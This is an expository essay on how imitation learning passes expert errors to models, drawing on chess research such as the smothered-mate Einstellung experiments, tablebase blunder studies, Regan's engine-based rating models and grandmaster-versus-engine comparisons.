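# When Imitating Human Experts Limits or Distorts What a Model Learns

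## What imitation learning copies and what counts as an expert's error

Imitation learning trains a model, usually a neural network, to do what a demonstrator did in the same situation. The demonstrator is the person or program whose actions make up the training data, such as a driver at a junction, a doctor writing a prescription, or a chess player choosing a move. Language models get much of their ability from this kind of training, by learning to predict the next word of text that people wrote. Imitation passes on the demonstrator's skill, but it can also pass on their mistakes. Chess is useful for studying these mistakes because computers can now identify errors made by even very strong players.

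### A position that strong players get wrong

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, gave 34 chess experts a position with White to move and asked for the shortest way to win. White starts with a queen check, Black's king moves into the corner, and White can then force checkmate in two ways. A knight check begins the "smothered mate", a queen sacrifice that every young player learns, and the whole line takes five moves. A less familiar queen move mates in three.

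All six grandmasters found the queen move. So did three of the six International Masters (the title below grandmaster), two of the 11 Masters and none of the 11 Candidate Masters. The other 23 of the 34 players chose the knight check, though they were capable of finding the shorter mate. All 23 found it when the experimenters moved one black bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Twelve other experts, shown both solutions, guessed that 74% of Masters would see the queen move, but only 18% did.

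Now suppose someone trains a model on the choices of these 34 players. What will it play?

### Learning by prediction

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioral cloning, which trains a model to predict the demonstrator's next action. Each training example pairs a situation with the action the demonstrator took there. The model assigns a probability to each possible action, and training adjusts the model to raise the probabilities of the recorded actions. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy, which is the average penalty over all examples. The penalty for one example is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the recorded action. It is 0 if the model was certain of that action, 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if the model gave it 1%.

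Take the 34 answers as the training data. If the model gives the knight check probability q and the queen move the rest, its average penalty is

−(23/34) ln q − (11/34) ln(1 − q)

which is smallest when q is 23/34, about 0.68. So the best possible imitator prefers the knight check by two to one, with a penalty of 0.63. A model that had somehow worked out the right answer, and gave the queen move 99%, would score 3.12, roughly five times worse. More training on the same data would push it back toward the mistake. Nothing in the formula refers to whether a move was good.

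The model's choice of move also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly it favors its most probable output. At temperature 1, it draws moves in the proportions it learned. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At 0.5, the share of the knight check grows from 68% to 81%, and near zero the model plays it every time. If the six grandmasters were the only demonstrators, the same procedure would give the queen move every time.

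This exact position would rarely appear in a real model's training data. The model would have to generalize from similar positions, where the smothered mate is usually the right idea, and that probably makes the error more likely.

Users of imitation learning don't consider any of this a defect. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) notes that the learner receives only the action the expert selected and, by design, is not generally meant to outperform the expert. It adds that flawed experts can introduce bias and errors into the data. Some systems are meant to reproduce those errors. *Chessformer* (2026) describes Maia-3, a network that uses the position and both players' ratings to predict the move a human played in fast online games from 2023 to 2025. Faithfully copying a natural mistake is a success for a tutoring program, and a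 failure only if the model is supposed to play well.

### Where a model's mistakes come from

A wrong move by an imitator can have three different origins, and they call for different remedies.

Random errors are mistakes that vary between demonstrators or occasions. Suppose 100 players face the same position, 40 find the right move, and the other 60 split evenly among six wrong moves. The right move is still the most common, so a model that learns these proportions exactly and plays at low temperature will almost always choose it, even though most of the players missed it.

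A shared error is a mistake that many demonstrators make in the same situation and in the same direction. In the smothered-mate position, 32% of the players were right, fairly close to the 40% in the invented case, yet low temperature makes the model wrong every time. How often the experts err matters less here than whether their errors concentrate on one move. The theorems on when an imitator can outplay its demonstrators depend on whether errors are shared in this way.

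*Otter* (2026), which presents another predictor of human moves, reports that its model favors sensible moves even where the player made a major error, because such errors are rare in the data. This holds for the model's top choice, but a model that matched human frequencies exactly would still give each rare error a small probability and would occasionally play one when sampled at temperature 1.

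The remaining source of error is the learner's own failure to copy. The network may be too small or the examples too few, or the model may reach situations the demonstrators never encountered. One badly copied action leads to an unfamiliar situation, where the next action is more likely to be bad too. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) covers this as covariate shift and compounding errors. It then describes Dataset Aggregation, an interactive extension of behavioral cloning in which the demonstrator also supplies the action for situations the learner reached by itself. This corrects the copying but not the demonstrator's own errors, which carry over into the new labels.

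A model that imitates poorly can make the same mistakes as one that accurately imitates weak players, but sometimes an experiment can tell the two apart. Maia-2, an earlier relative of Maia-3, also takes a rating as input. *Playing Dumb* (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a serious error at the lowest rating setting but predicts the best move, as judged by a much stronger program, at higher settings. The network can evidently produce the right move in those positions. It outputs the wrong one at the low setting because it predicts that weak players would choose it.

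Chess players who learned the same patterns have the same first idea, so they miss the same better solution. Psychologists use the term "Einstellung" for a familiar solution that blocks a better one. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, describes a follow-up with an eye tracker. Candidate Masters reported that they were looking for a shorter mate, but their eyes stayed mostly on the squares that mattered for the smothered mate. Their first idea steered their attention to whatever supported it.

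Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested 17 experts on four problems, each with a familiar-looking check and a better move elsewhere on the board. Eight experts chose the familiar move in the one problem where it was decent, and none chose it in the other three, where it was a gross mistake. Four problems are not many, but the results suggest that experts make this kind of shared error mostly when the familiar move is good enough that they stop searching.

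### Caps and distortions

Errors that a model inherits from its demonstrators can cap its performance, distort its choices, or both. A cap is a limit on performance that more examples from the same demonstrators would not lift. A distortion is a systematic bias in the model's choices that it picks up from its demonstrators, however strong the model is overall.

Imitating experts can limit a model without distorting it. In some endgames, strong players might see four plausible moves, only one of which wins, and choose each equally often because they cannot tell which one it is. A model that imitates them would find the win a quarter of the time, and training it on another ten million games by the same players would not improve that rate. But it would not favor any particular wrong move.

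The smothered mate is the opposite case. At low temperature the imitator always chooses the knight check, a bias it learned from people, but White forces mate either way. If only winning counts, the bias does no harm, so it is a distortion but not a cap. If the aim is the shortest mate, it is also a cap, because the model takes five moves when three would be enough, and training on more games from the same players will not correct this.

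### How to tell that a move was wrong

Those two verdicts differed because the reference, the standard for judging whether a decision was right, had changed. Bilalić and colleagues concede in a footnote that the shorter line can hardly be called "better", since both lines force mate. So they ran a second experiment with the more natural instruction to find the best move. In one of its positions, a familiar knight check wins some material, while a less obvious queen sacrifice forces mate. Over four such problems, the strongest group (International Masters and grandmasters) found the best move 92% of the time, Masters 69% and Candidate Masters 35%.

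Chess has several references, and later evidence depends on which one the researchers used.

The Elo rating judges players, not moves. It is a number computed from game results, with a win worth one point and a draw half a point. A player who is D rating points ahead of an opponent should score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, which gives 0.91 for a lead of 400. Most amateurs have ratings between 1000 and 2000, and players above 2500 or 2600 are among the best in the world. The scale makes the smothered-mate result easier to appreciate. With the familiar solution on the board, experts did about as well as players some 600 points weaker did without it, and a lead of 600 normally means 0.97 points per game.

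An engine is a chess program that scores positions and proposes moves. The slides *Four Data Science Curveballs* describe engines as "vastly stronger than all human players", even on ordinary hardware. Engines measure one side's advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. If the best move would leave a player 80 centipawns ahead and the move played leaves them 30 ahead, the centipawn loss is 50. Researchers must still choose how large a loss counts as an error. *A Chess Firewall at Zero?* sets the threshold at 150 centipawns, but describes this choice as arbitrary and says such a loss may matter little to a player who is three pawns up. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) and the later *Playing Dumb* instead use a fall of ten percentage points in the estimated chance of winning, which partly avoids that problem.

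Engines can also be wrong. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows a position from a computer tournament in which only one move draws. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, put one side seven pawns ahead after searching 11 billion positions, and its score stayed above three pawns for over 100 moves. A neural network with a different playing style correctly identified the draw. If Stockfish had been used to grade the players' moves there, its error would have distorted the grades.

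The clearest standard for judging errors is the result under perfect play. Chess has no chance or hidden information, so every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if neither side errs. Nobody can compute the result for most positions, but endgame tablebases list it for positions with few pieces. Their builders work backward from checkmate. They first mark with a one every position in which the attacker can mate at once. Then, as ChessBase's *Perfect endgame play* explains, they mark with a two every position in which all the defender's moves lead to a one, with a three every position from which the attacker can reach a two, and so on until they can mark no more positions. The computer scientist Ken Thompson did this for queen against rook, one of the first endings to be solved completely. Tablebases now cover all positions with up to seven pieces, counting the kings.

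Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used tablebases to define a blunder without any threshold. They counted a move as a blunder if it worsened the result the player could have forced, from a win to a draw or a loss, or from a draw to a loss. They preferred this definition to engine scores because an engine may rank one move above another when both lead to the same result, and an error label based on that ranking mixes the human's mistakes with the engine's quirks. They acknowledge the limitation that a tablebase treats two drawing moves as equal even when one sets the opponent far harder problems.

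### Why chess, and how far it resembles other work

Anderson and colleagues wanted a task with a great many recorded decisions, hard enough that even the best people fail at it, and with correct answers that a computer can look up. They used chess, extracting 24.6 million decisions from about 200 million amateur games on an internet server and 880,000 from one million tournament games. For every decision, the board had six pieces or fewer and the player to move was not already in a lost position.

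The data is large enough that some of these positions occur thousands of times, so researchers can compare how often different players err in the same position. Anderson (2017) found several common endings in which stronger amateurs throw away a forced win more often than weaker ones. So the errors that come with skill include lost wins as well as harmless detours like the longer mate.

Errors are harder to identify in most expert work than in chess. A doctor or a judge has several aims at once, works with partial information, and may never learn how the case turned out. Chess players who err tend to lose soon afterward, which should weed out some bad habits that would survive in a field with slower feedback. However, many of the recorded games gave each player three minutes in total, so the data contain more hasty decisions than a set of considered medical opinions would. Bilalić and colleagues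 propose that the mechanism they saw in chess players also affects doctors, scientists and political experts, but the eye movements of Candidate Masters cannot establish whether it does.

The largest difference is that chess moves can be checked against tablebases and players stronger than the experts. In many other fields, expert opinion is the best available reference, and the model learns from that same opinion. This leaves open which of the demonstrators' errors remain after training and how anyone could detect them without a better reference.

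## Expert error in solved chess endgames

Anderson and colleagues used endgame tablebases to study whether players' errors depend on their skill, the time they have, or the difficulty of the position. The answer matters for imitation because anyone training a model on expert games has to decide whose moves to include.

### Building the table

Tablebase programs work backward from checkmate. The economists Salant and Spenkuch (2021) explain in *Complexity and Choice* that a program starts with three-piece positions and counts any it cannot mark as a win or a loss as a draw. It then does the same for four, five and six pieces, using the results it already has when a capture leads to a smaller position. The program relies on no opinions about good chess, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the correct moves are sometimes counter-intuitive.

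Salant and Spenkuch print a position that illustrates what the finished table contains. White has a king, queen and pawn against a king, rook and knight. Of White's 23 legal moves, three win, ten draw and ten lose. The quickest win captures the undefended rook and leads to mate in 19 moves, counting both sides' moves. The slowest takes 47.

Under the tablebase definition, 20 of these 23 moves are blunders and the other three are equally correct. Labels based on engine scores can be less reliable. *Can We Solve Chess One Day* (2010) recounts a game in which many programs rated a move by Viswanathan Anand, then world champion, as a blunder that allowed a draw. Anand had looked 11 moves ahead and seen that the move won.

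Anderson and colleagues applied this test to their amateur and tournament games. They excluded lost positions and positions in which every move was safe. If a position came up twice in the same game, they counted only the first occurrence.

### Blunder potential

The study's measure of difficulty is a position's blunder potential, the chance that a player moving at random would blunder. If b of the position's n legal moves are blunders, its blunder potential is b/n. In the example it is 20/23, or 0.87.

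Players do much better than random, and one formula describes roughly how much better. Suppose a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. The n − b sound moves then have a combined weight of c(n − b), the blunders have a weight of b, and the chance of a blunder is

b / (c(n − b) + b)

Anderson and colleagues found that c of about 15 fits the amateurs and about 100 fits the tournament players. For the position above, the formula predicts

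- 20 / (15 × 3 + 20) = 20/65, or 31%, for amateurs
- 20 / (100 × 3 + 20) = 20/320, or 6%, for tournament players.

Real players would surely do better than that here, since almost anyone would take a free rook. The formula describes an average over many positions with the same blunder potential and does not account for how easy the right move is to see. Anderson and colleagues found that, in positions with only one sound move, players erred more often on average when there were more wrong moves available. They had considered that such positions might be easy instead, because the sound move is often an obvious recapture.

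### How much skill and time matter

How often players blundered depended more on the position than on the player. Among amateurs rated 1200 to 1800, the weakest blundered less often at a given blunder potential than the strongest did when it was 0.2 higher. The pattern also held across the two groups of games, with players rated 2700 blundering more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3. Using the average c for each group, the formula gives rates of about 8% and 3%.

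Skill still helped at every level of difficulty, and by about the same proportion. It helped least when players were almost out of time. In the amateurs' three-minute games, Anderson and colleagues found blunder rates of about 5% to 7.5% with ten seconds left, depending on rating. As the clock approached zero, players of every rating blundered about 11% of the time. With more than ten seconds left, extra time made little difference, so someone collecting games to train a model could drop the moves made in the final seconds and keep most of the data.

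Players blundered on 4% of the moves they made almost instantly and on more than 8% of those that took over three seconds. This is probably because players take longer when they know they are unsure, rather than because thinking longer causes mistakes, and the extra time doesn't seem to fully make up for what they don't know. The pattern held even among players facing the same position, which suggests that those who moved at once were more likely to know the ending. Slower moves may therefore be less reliable examples for a model to imitate.

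To compare these influences, Anderson and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a player had blundered. Half the decisions in the sample were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What the model knew | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Blunder potential only | 73% |
| All measures of difficulty | 75% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Time left | 53% |
| Difficulty, ratings and time | 75% |

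Once the model had the measures of difficulty, adding players' ratings and time did not improve its predictions. In an online quiz with a similar task, 720 human players saw pairs of positions from real games and chose the one in which White had blundered. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the model, although they could study the board and the model relied almost entirely on blunder potential.

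These percentages depend on how varied the sample was. Its positions ranged from nearly harmless to full of traps, so difficulty could account for much of the variation in errors. When Anderson and colleagues made predictions separately for each of 25 common positions, the player's rating alone gave 62% accuracy. Ratings therefore help predict who will err in a particular position, even though they are little help in predicting where errors will occur.

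The gap between a c of 15 and a c of 100 may also overstate the effect of skill, because tournament players usually have far more than three minutes. Salant and Spenkuch compared stronger and weaker players on the same server, using 227 million endgame decisions by about 237,000 experienced players on Lichess, a free chess site. In every position, the player had at least one winning move and at least one that gave up the win. Players made a mistake 6% of the time. Titled players, such as masters and grandmasters, erred only 0.8 percentage points less often than untitled players in comparable positions. The difference was clear only when the shortest win took more than about 25 moves, counting both sides, and it grew in slower games. The untitled players were experienced too, so a comparison with beginners would show a larger gap.

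### Endings in which stronger players do worse

Averaged over all positions, blunder rates fall steadily as ratings rise. For the most common endings, Anderson and colleagues could plot the blunder rate against rating for each exact position. In some positions, the blunder rate fell as expected. In others, which they call "skill-neutral", it stayed about the same, and in several, which they call "skill-anomalous", it rose.

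Anderson and colleagues considered two innocent explanations for the pattern. A strong player might give up something now for a better chance later, but in each of these examples the player had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so giving up the win gained nothing. Stronger players might also have been moving faster. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only players who had at least ten seconds left and had spent more than 0.735 seconds on the move, the median for these positions, and the pattern remained. Three quarters of a second is still too little time for careful thought, though, and the same players might do better in a slow game.

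A third possibility is that stronger and weaker players reach the same ending in different ways. Earlier moves almost never affect which moves are correct, but they do affect what people play. For more than 10% of common positions, the blunder rate differed by at least five percentage points depending on which of the two most frequent moves the opponent had just made, and for more than 1% it differed by at least 20 points. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the previous move may direct a player's attention, as in the Einstellung experiments, or may indicate how well the player understands that particular game. If strong players tend to reach the position by the more misleading route, this could explain part of the anomaly.

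The explanation Anderson and colleagues discuss at most length is that people sometimes get worse at a task before they get better. Young children learning English first say "spoke", switch to "speaked" once they learn the past-tense rule, and return to "spoke" when they learn the exceptions. An improving chess player might likewise learn a useful rule and apply it in an ending where it fails. The researchers expect even stronger players to handle these positions correctly, but they had too few examples to check.

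Players may fail to notice and correct such a habit partly because the result of a game is a poor guide to whether a move was right. In the Lichess data, when a player threw away a forced win, the opponent often erred in return. The player still won 31% of those games and lost only 19%.

Positions where stronger players err more often make it harder to choose demonstrators. Suppose, using invented numbers, that players rated 1200 throw away the win in one such ending 20% of the time and players rated 1800 do so 30% of the time. A model that faithfully copied the 1800 players would blunder more often there than one that copied the 1200 players. A model that takes a rating as input would play this ending worse when the user raised the rating from 1200 to 1800.

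Choosing stronger players would still improve the model's play overall, because they do better in most positions. The higher average score would hide worse play in the exceptions, which would show up only if someone checked individual positions against a tablebase. It isn't clear how much worse the play would be or how often. Anderson and colleagues found several anomalous positions among the most common ones, but they don't estimate how frequent such positions are in endgames generally.

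### Which wrong moves players choose

Blunder rates alone don't show whether errors are random or shared. Suppose a position has three winning moves and 20 blunders, as in the earlier example, and amateurs blunder 31% of the time. The formula treats all blunders as equally likely, so about 1.5% of players would choose each one. If the other players divide evenly among the winning moves, 23% would choose each of those. An imitator at low temperature would then always choose a winning move, and so would a vote among the demonstrators.

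If all the blundering players choose the same tempting move, it becomes the most popular move on the board, with 31%, and the imitator gives up the win every time, even though 69% of the players it learned from chose a winning move. At the 6% blunder rate that the formula predicts for tournament players, a blunder would be far less popular than any of the winning moves, even if every blundering player chose the same one.

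The blunder rates that Anderson and colleagues report don't distinguish these cases, but one of their later results suggests that some blunders are more tempting than others. They looked at how easily the opponent could go wrong on the move after a blunder. When only one move was sound, players blundered more often if the wrong moves were hard to punish, which makes sense because such moves look safer than they are. When only one move was a blunder, the relationship was reversed, and they don't explain why.

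Salant and Spenkuch (2024), in *Complexity and Satisficing*, studied how players choose among moves. They measured a move's complexity mainly by its depth, the number of moves to checkmate if the winning side plays as fast as possible and the losing side holds out as long as possible. A mate in three is easy to verify, while a mate in 60 may be impossible for any human to verify. Players chose winning moves less often as depth increased. An extra 18 moves of depth lowered a winning move's share of choices by 14 percentage points, a large drop relative to the average share of 17%. Players chose losing moves more often as depth increased. The estimates imply that an extra 13 moves of depth raised a losing move's share from about 0.47% to 0.66%.

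An experiment with 3,966 online players tested whether depth makes moves harder to judge. Each participant saw up to 25 positions with one move highlighted and had to say whether that move won, drew or lost. Participants made more errors on deeper moves, even though they did not have to choose a move themselves.

Players therefore share a tendency to choose losing moves that are hard to refute and to miss wins that are hard to see. However, this pattern covers only a small part of the errors. About five in six mistakes in the Lichess data turned a win into a draw, and drawing moves have no depth because neither side can force mate. Salant and Spenkuch found that replacing one losing move with a drawing move raised the chance of a mistake by 0.84 percentage points, or 14% of the average rate, but this doesn't show whether players tend to choose the same drawing move.

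The answer may depend on how people search for a move. Salant and Spenkuch compared two accounts. A maximizer evaluates several moves and picks the one that seems best, while a satisficer considers moves one at a time and plays the first that seems good enough. If one winning move becomes harder to judge, a satisficer is more likely to reject it and go on to another, and so plays the other winning moves more often. A maximizer plays them less often, because the estimate of the harder move becomes less accurate and will sometimes be much too high.

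In the data, players chose the other winning moves more often, including in slow games. Maximizing, as the paper defines it, could be rejected for more than 80% of the 61,337 players with at least 1,000 decisions each. That definition assumes that complexity doesn't affect which moves a player considers. A maximizer who overlooks complicated moves could produce the same pattern. The paper partly addresses this with positions where every winning move is very deep, so that none stands out as easy. Players chose the other moves more often there too.

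If players stop at the first acceptable move, they will make the same errors when the same move occurs to everyone first, as with the smothered mate, and more random errors when they think of different moves first. Researchers could use existing records to estimate how often each happens by counting how often players at each rating level chose each wrong move in endings that occur thousands of times.

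Even a complete count would cover only simple endings, mostly played very fast. The Lichess players averaged 1.7 seconds per move. Salant and Spenkuch repeated their main tests on international tournament games and got broadly similar results, though 4 of the 20 estimates were too imprecise to show a direction. For most of a chess game, there are more pieces on the board than any tablebase covers, so researchers have to judge those moves with engines.

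## Systematic biases found by judging whole games with chess engines

Researchers grade a player over a whole game by averaging the centipawn loss an engine calculates for each of the player's moves. The scores depend on the search depth, which is how many moves ahead the engine searches, counting both sides' moves. The move an engine rates best often changes as it searches deeper, so researchers use the same depth for all the games they compare.

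The scores depend on the search depth, which is how many moves ahead the engine searches, counting both sides' moves. An engine's choice of best move often changes as it searches deeper, so researchers use the same depth for all the games they compare.

Average centipawn loss tracks playing strength closely. In *When Data Serves Turkey*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan (2016) analyzed 2.9 million positions from 48,416 games between players with nearly equal ratings and found that average loss fell in an almost perfectly straight line as ratings rose. But a measure that ranks players well over thousands of moves can still be inaccurate for particular kinds of position.

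### Lopsided positions

In Regan's data, players rated 2600 lost about 6 centipawns per move when the game was even and about 12 when they were 75 centipawns ahead. Taken at face value, these figures mean that strong grandmasters play twice as badly with a moderate lead.

Regan had seen the pattern in earlier work with Guy Haworth, *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011). Average losses grew steadily as positions moved away from equality, and they were larger for players who were behind than for players ahead by the same amount. Regan and Haworth suggest that a player who is far ahead may care less about small differences in score, while a player who is behind may take risks that a deep search can refute but a human opponent might not. They had expected this to matter only when one side was more than a pawn ahead.

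They therefore scaled the losses. When one side leads by x pawns, each small loss counts for 1/(1 + x) of its size. A player who drops a pawn from an even position gets a scaled loss of ln 2, or 0.69, while falling from three pawns ahead to two counts as 0.29. The scaling also treats the two sides differently, since going from one pawn ahead to level counts as 0.69 and going from one pawn behind to two behind counts as 0.41.

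Scaling changes some conclusions a great deal. Extending Regan's straight-line fit to a loss of zero puts perfect play at a rating of about 3200 with the raw losses and near 3400 with the scaled losses. The raw estimate is below the published ratings of the two engines that produced the scores, 3337 and 3354. Both lines fit the data extremely well, so Regan could not have chosen between them by quality of fit.

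If grandmasters do become careless when they are ahead, scaling that evens out their losses will also hide the evidence of that bias. Regan reports that he and his colleague Tamal Biswas found evidence against the view that the pattern is rational, so carelessness and misperception remain possible explanations.

*A Chess Firewall at Zero?* reports that players blunder about half as often when the engine puts them very slightly ahead. Regan predicts that this drop would not appear in games where draws are rare or the rules forbid repeating a position. If he is right, the drop may have as much to do with how engines score drawn positions as with how people think.

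### A model of how players choose

Another weakness of average loss is that some positions offer many more chances to go wrong than others. A player who prefers quiet games will lose fewer centipawns than an equally skilled player who prefers complicated ones.

Regan and Haworth dealt with this by modeling the probability of every legal move. They used the engine Rybka 3 to score up to 50 moves per position at depth 13. Rybka probably played at a rating of 2650 to 2700 at that depth, so it was no stronger than the best players in the data. If δ is a move's scaled loss, the model first computes

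y = exp(−(δ/s)^c)

and then sets the move's probability to p₀^(1/y), where p₀ is the probability of the best move. The value of p₀ is whatever makes all the probabilities add up to one.

The number s is the player's sensitivity. A smaller s means the player is better at telling apart moves that are nearly equal. The number c is consistency, and a larger c means fewer big mistakes. Regan and Haworth fitted both to tournament games between players close to the same rating. For games from 2006 to 2009 they found:

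| Elo rating | s | c | Played the engine's first choice | Average scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.080 | 0.513 | 56% | 0.056 |
| 2200 | 0.120 | 0.478 | 48% | 0.092 |
| 1600 | 0.168 | 0.436 | 43% | 0.137 |

Suppose a player in an even position has only two legal moves, and one is 10 centipawns worse than the other. With these values, the model predicts that a player rated 2700 will choose the better move 68% of the time and a player rated 1600 will choose it 63% of the time. If the gap is a full pawn, the figures are 90% and 79%, so the difference in skill is clearer when the gap between the moves is larger.

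In *Psychometric Modeling of Decision Making Via Game Play*, Regan and Biswas used the model to rate players by their moves instead of their results. They fitted s and c to a player's moves, calculated how much a player with those values would lose on a fixed set of positions, and converted that loss to an Elo rating. Because everyone is judged on the same positions, preferring quiet games no longer raises a player's rating. Across the world championship matches from 1972 to 2012, the average rating from moves was 2739, compared with an average official rating of 2741. Estimates from single matches were much rougher. The 2012 match was rated 2949, with a margin of error of about 150 points, although the two players' official ratings averaged 2759.

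The model describes how often players go wrong and how badly, but doesn't capture much about which wrong move they choose. It assigns equal probability to moves with the same engine score, even if one is a trap that catches nearly everyone. It would therefore miss the shared errors that matter most to an imitator.

Regan and Haworth did find one sign that this assumption fails. When several moves tied for best, players at every skill level chose the one the engine listed first significantly more often, even though they never saw the list. Regan and Haworth speculate that the engine had scored that move higher earlier in its search, and that people also prefer moves whose merits are visible early.

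### Moves that look better or worse than they are

Biswas tested this idea by tracking how a move's score changes as the engine searches deeper. A sacrifice, for example, may look like a simple loss of material until the search reaches the resulting advantage. Regan (2015) reports in *Depth of Satisficing* that players rated 2700 found the best move about 70% of the time when its score rose little with depth, but only 30% of the time when it rose a great deal.

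The opposite case is a move that looks good until the search goes deep enough to refute it. In the 2008 world championship match, Vladimir Kramnik captured a pawn with his knight against Viswanathan Anand. The engine Stockfish 6 also rated the capture as good at depths 9 to 14, because White seemed to come out a pawn ahead. At depth 15 it found a surprising knight move for Black that led to an unstoppable pawn. Kramnik had missed this move and resigned when Anand played it.

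Biswas and Regan then analyzed more than a million moves from about 17,500 tournament games. For the mistakes at each rating level, they found the search depth at which the engine, on average, switched from preferring the moves played to preferring the best moves. This depth was near zero for novices and rose steadily with rating, but even for the best players it was barely above 10. It was lower between moves 26 and 40, when players are often short of time.

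In these results, as in the endgames, experts err toward moves with hidden flaws and away from moves with hidden merits. They are likely to share these errors, since players who stop calculating at a similar point will see the same apparent advantage. Using stronger demonstrators would probably replace shallow mistakes with deeper ones instead of removing the tendency. However, the depths describe the engine's search and don't mean that a grandmaster looks ten moves ahead.

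Regan has since added a third number for each player to his model, alongside sensitivity and consistency. *Chess Research and Public Interests* (Regan, 2026) describes this number, which is related to how deeply the player thinks. He trained this version on in-person games from 2010 to 2019, with ratings from 1025 to 2825.

Chess teachers also commonly claim that players overlook retreats, especially long backward moves by a queen or bishop, because they search for ways to go forward. They also say that strong players habitually follow rules taught to beginners in positions where those rules don't apply. A player who has learned to count a queen as nine pawns may be slow to consider giving it up for less, though chess authorities disagree about whether a queen is worth nine pawns or ten.

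Both claims are plausible, but these engine studies don't measure them. Regan's model uses only the engine's scores, so it treats a missed retreat like any other missed move. Testing whether players overlook retreats would require comparing how often they find retreats and forward moves that have the same scores at every depth. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that players might miss retreats only because the benefits tend to appear at greater search depths.

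The closest evidence on taught rules comes from the smothered-mate experiments and from the endings in which stronger amateurs blunder more often than weaker ones. A misapplied rule is only one possible explanation for the pattern in the endings.

### Grandmasters and an engine of similar strength

Engine scores alone don't show whether a player's errors come from human biases or from the limits of looking only so far ahead. A player who errs more in complicated positions may just be facing harder problems, and an engine of the same strength might err more there too. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) therefore compared people with such an engine in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*.

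They collected 106,391 moves from about 2,000 games in 97 tournaments between 2014 and 2017. All the players were rated at least 2500 and had at least two hours for the game. The researchers left out each player's first 15 moves, which grandmasters often prepare at home.

For every position, they ran the engine Stockfish 8 at two strengths. One version searched to depth 21 and had an estimated rating of 3150, well above any human. The other searched to depth 12 and had an estimated rating of about 2700, similar to the players. The stronger version scored both the human's move and the weaker version's move. If the human's move lost 20 centipawns and the weaker version's move lost 50, the human did better by 30.

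The human and the weaker engine did equally well on 60% of moves. Strittmatter and colleagues call the rest deviations from the benchmark, whether the human's move was better or worse than the engine's. They compared moves by the same player in the same game to estimate how circumstances changed the chance of each kind of deviation. The table gives these changes in percentage points.

| Circumstance | Human did better than the engine | Human did worse |
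|---|---|---|
| More than half a pawn ahead | +0.1 | +7.9 |
| More than half a pawn behind | +3.1 | −2.5 |
| One more hour left on the clock | +3.9 | −2.5 |
| Ten more moves already played | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| Ten more seconds for the strong engine to finish its search | +1.2 | +1.5 |

The first two rows are relative to balanced positions. The two changes of 0.1 are too small to distinguish from zero.

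Being ahead had the largest effect. This agrees with the doubling of losses that Regan saw, and is harder to dismiss because the weaker engine faced the same positions. But the effect may not reflect mistakes in practice. Strittmatter and colleagues suggest that players who are ahead may choose safer or simpler moves. A grandmaster who trades pieces to reach an easily won ending might give up 50 centipawns and still improve the chance of winning. Telling caution from carelessness would require knowing how the games ended.

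Whether people play better under the pressure of being behind depends on how the researchers measured performance. Players who were behind beat the engine more often and lost to it less often. But when the researchers measured the size of the difference in pawns, with large differences compressed, players who were behind did slightly worse than the engine. They seem to have made fewer mistakes, but larger ones.

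Players with less time made fewer moves that improved on the engine and more that fell short of it. The effect was smaller for stronger players. Fatigue is harder to judge because the researchers only knew how many moves each player had made. Later in the game, players improved on the engine less often but didn't fall short of it more often. Tiredness could explain this, but so could the different kinds of position that arise late in a game.

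Complexity increased both kinds of deviation by similar amounts. In difficult positions, the quality of grandmasters' moves therefore varied more, but on average it hardly fell relative to an engine with similar limits.

The overall pattern was much the same when Strittmatter and colleagues used Komodo, an engine with a different style of play, and when they included players rated as low as 2000. The results are therefore less likely to come from a quirk of Stockfish or to apply only to elite players.

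### Whether quick moves are worse

Strittmatter and colleagues also looked at how long players spent on each move. Their estimates show that faster moves departed from the benchmark less often and were better on balance. Each extra minute of thought raised the chance of a deviation by 2.2 percentage points, the chance of doing better than the engine by 0.7 points, and the chance of doing worse by 1.5. They also state in their abstract that faster moves did better, but they say there that these moves departed from the benchmark more often, which their estimates contradict.

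The researchers credit the good results of quick moves to intuition and experience. A simpler explanation, as with the endgame data, is that players move quickly when they know what to do. The estimates adjust for complexity, but only as measured by the time the engine needed. A position that takes an engine a long time may be easy for a person who recognizes it, and the reverse is also possible.

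Even so, disagreement with a benchmark is a poor definition of error. By these estimates, about a third of the extra deviations on slower moves were improvements. Removing every move that a 2700-rated engine would not have played from a set of training games would therefore remove some of the grandmasters' best decisions along with their mistakes.

Some departures from the engine's choice may also be deliberate. Both versions of Stockfish evaluate moves as if the opponent will reply as well as the engine can. A human player can choose a move that is slightly worse against perfect play but hard for this opponent to answer.

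### Gambits

The clearest examples are gambits, openings in which a player gives up material, usually a pawn, to get active pieces. *Gambits* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2022) uses Stockfish 14 to score several of them. The player is 25 centipawns behind after the Evans Gambit, 76 after the King's Gambit and 256 after the Stafford Gambit. The last deficit corresponds to a 19% chance of winning under the paper's formula.

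Maharaj and colleagues conclude that gambits are irrational, because a player who didn't offer one would have a better position against best play. They suggest that players like the chance of a quick win enough to accept worse odds overall. But they also report that gambits do well among amateurs, since the opponent has to defend accurately to keep the advantage. If most opponents don't, offering the gambit may be the better choice in practice. Maharaj and colleagues expect gambits to work less well against stronger opponents.

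Holdaway and Vul studied more than a billion online games and found that players change how much risk they take depending on the opponent. Sensible players would do this, and the finding doesn't by itself show that people take too much or too little risk.

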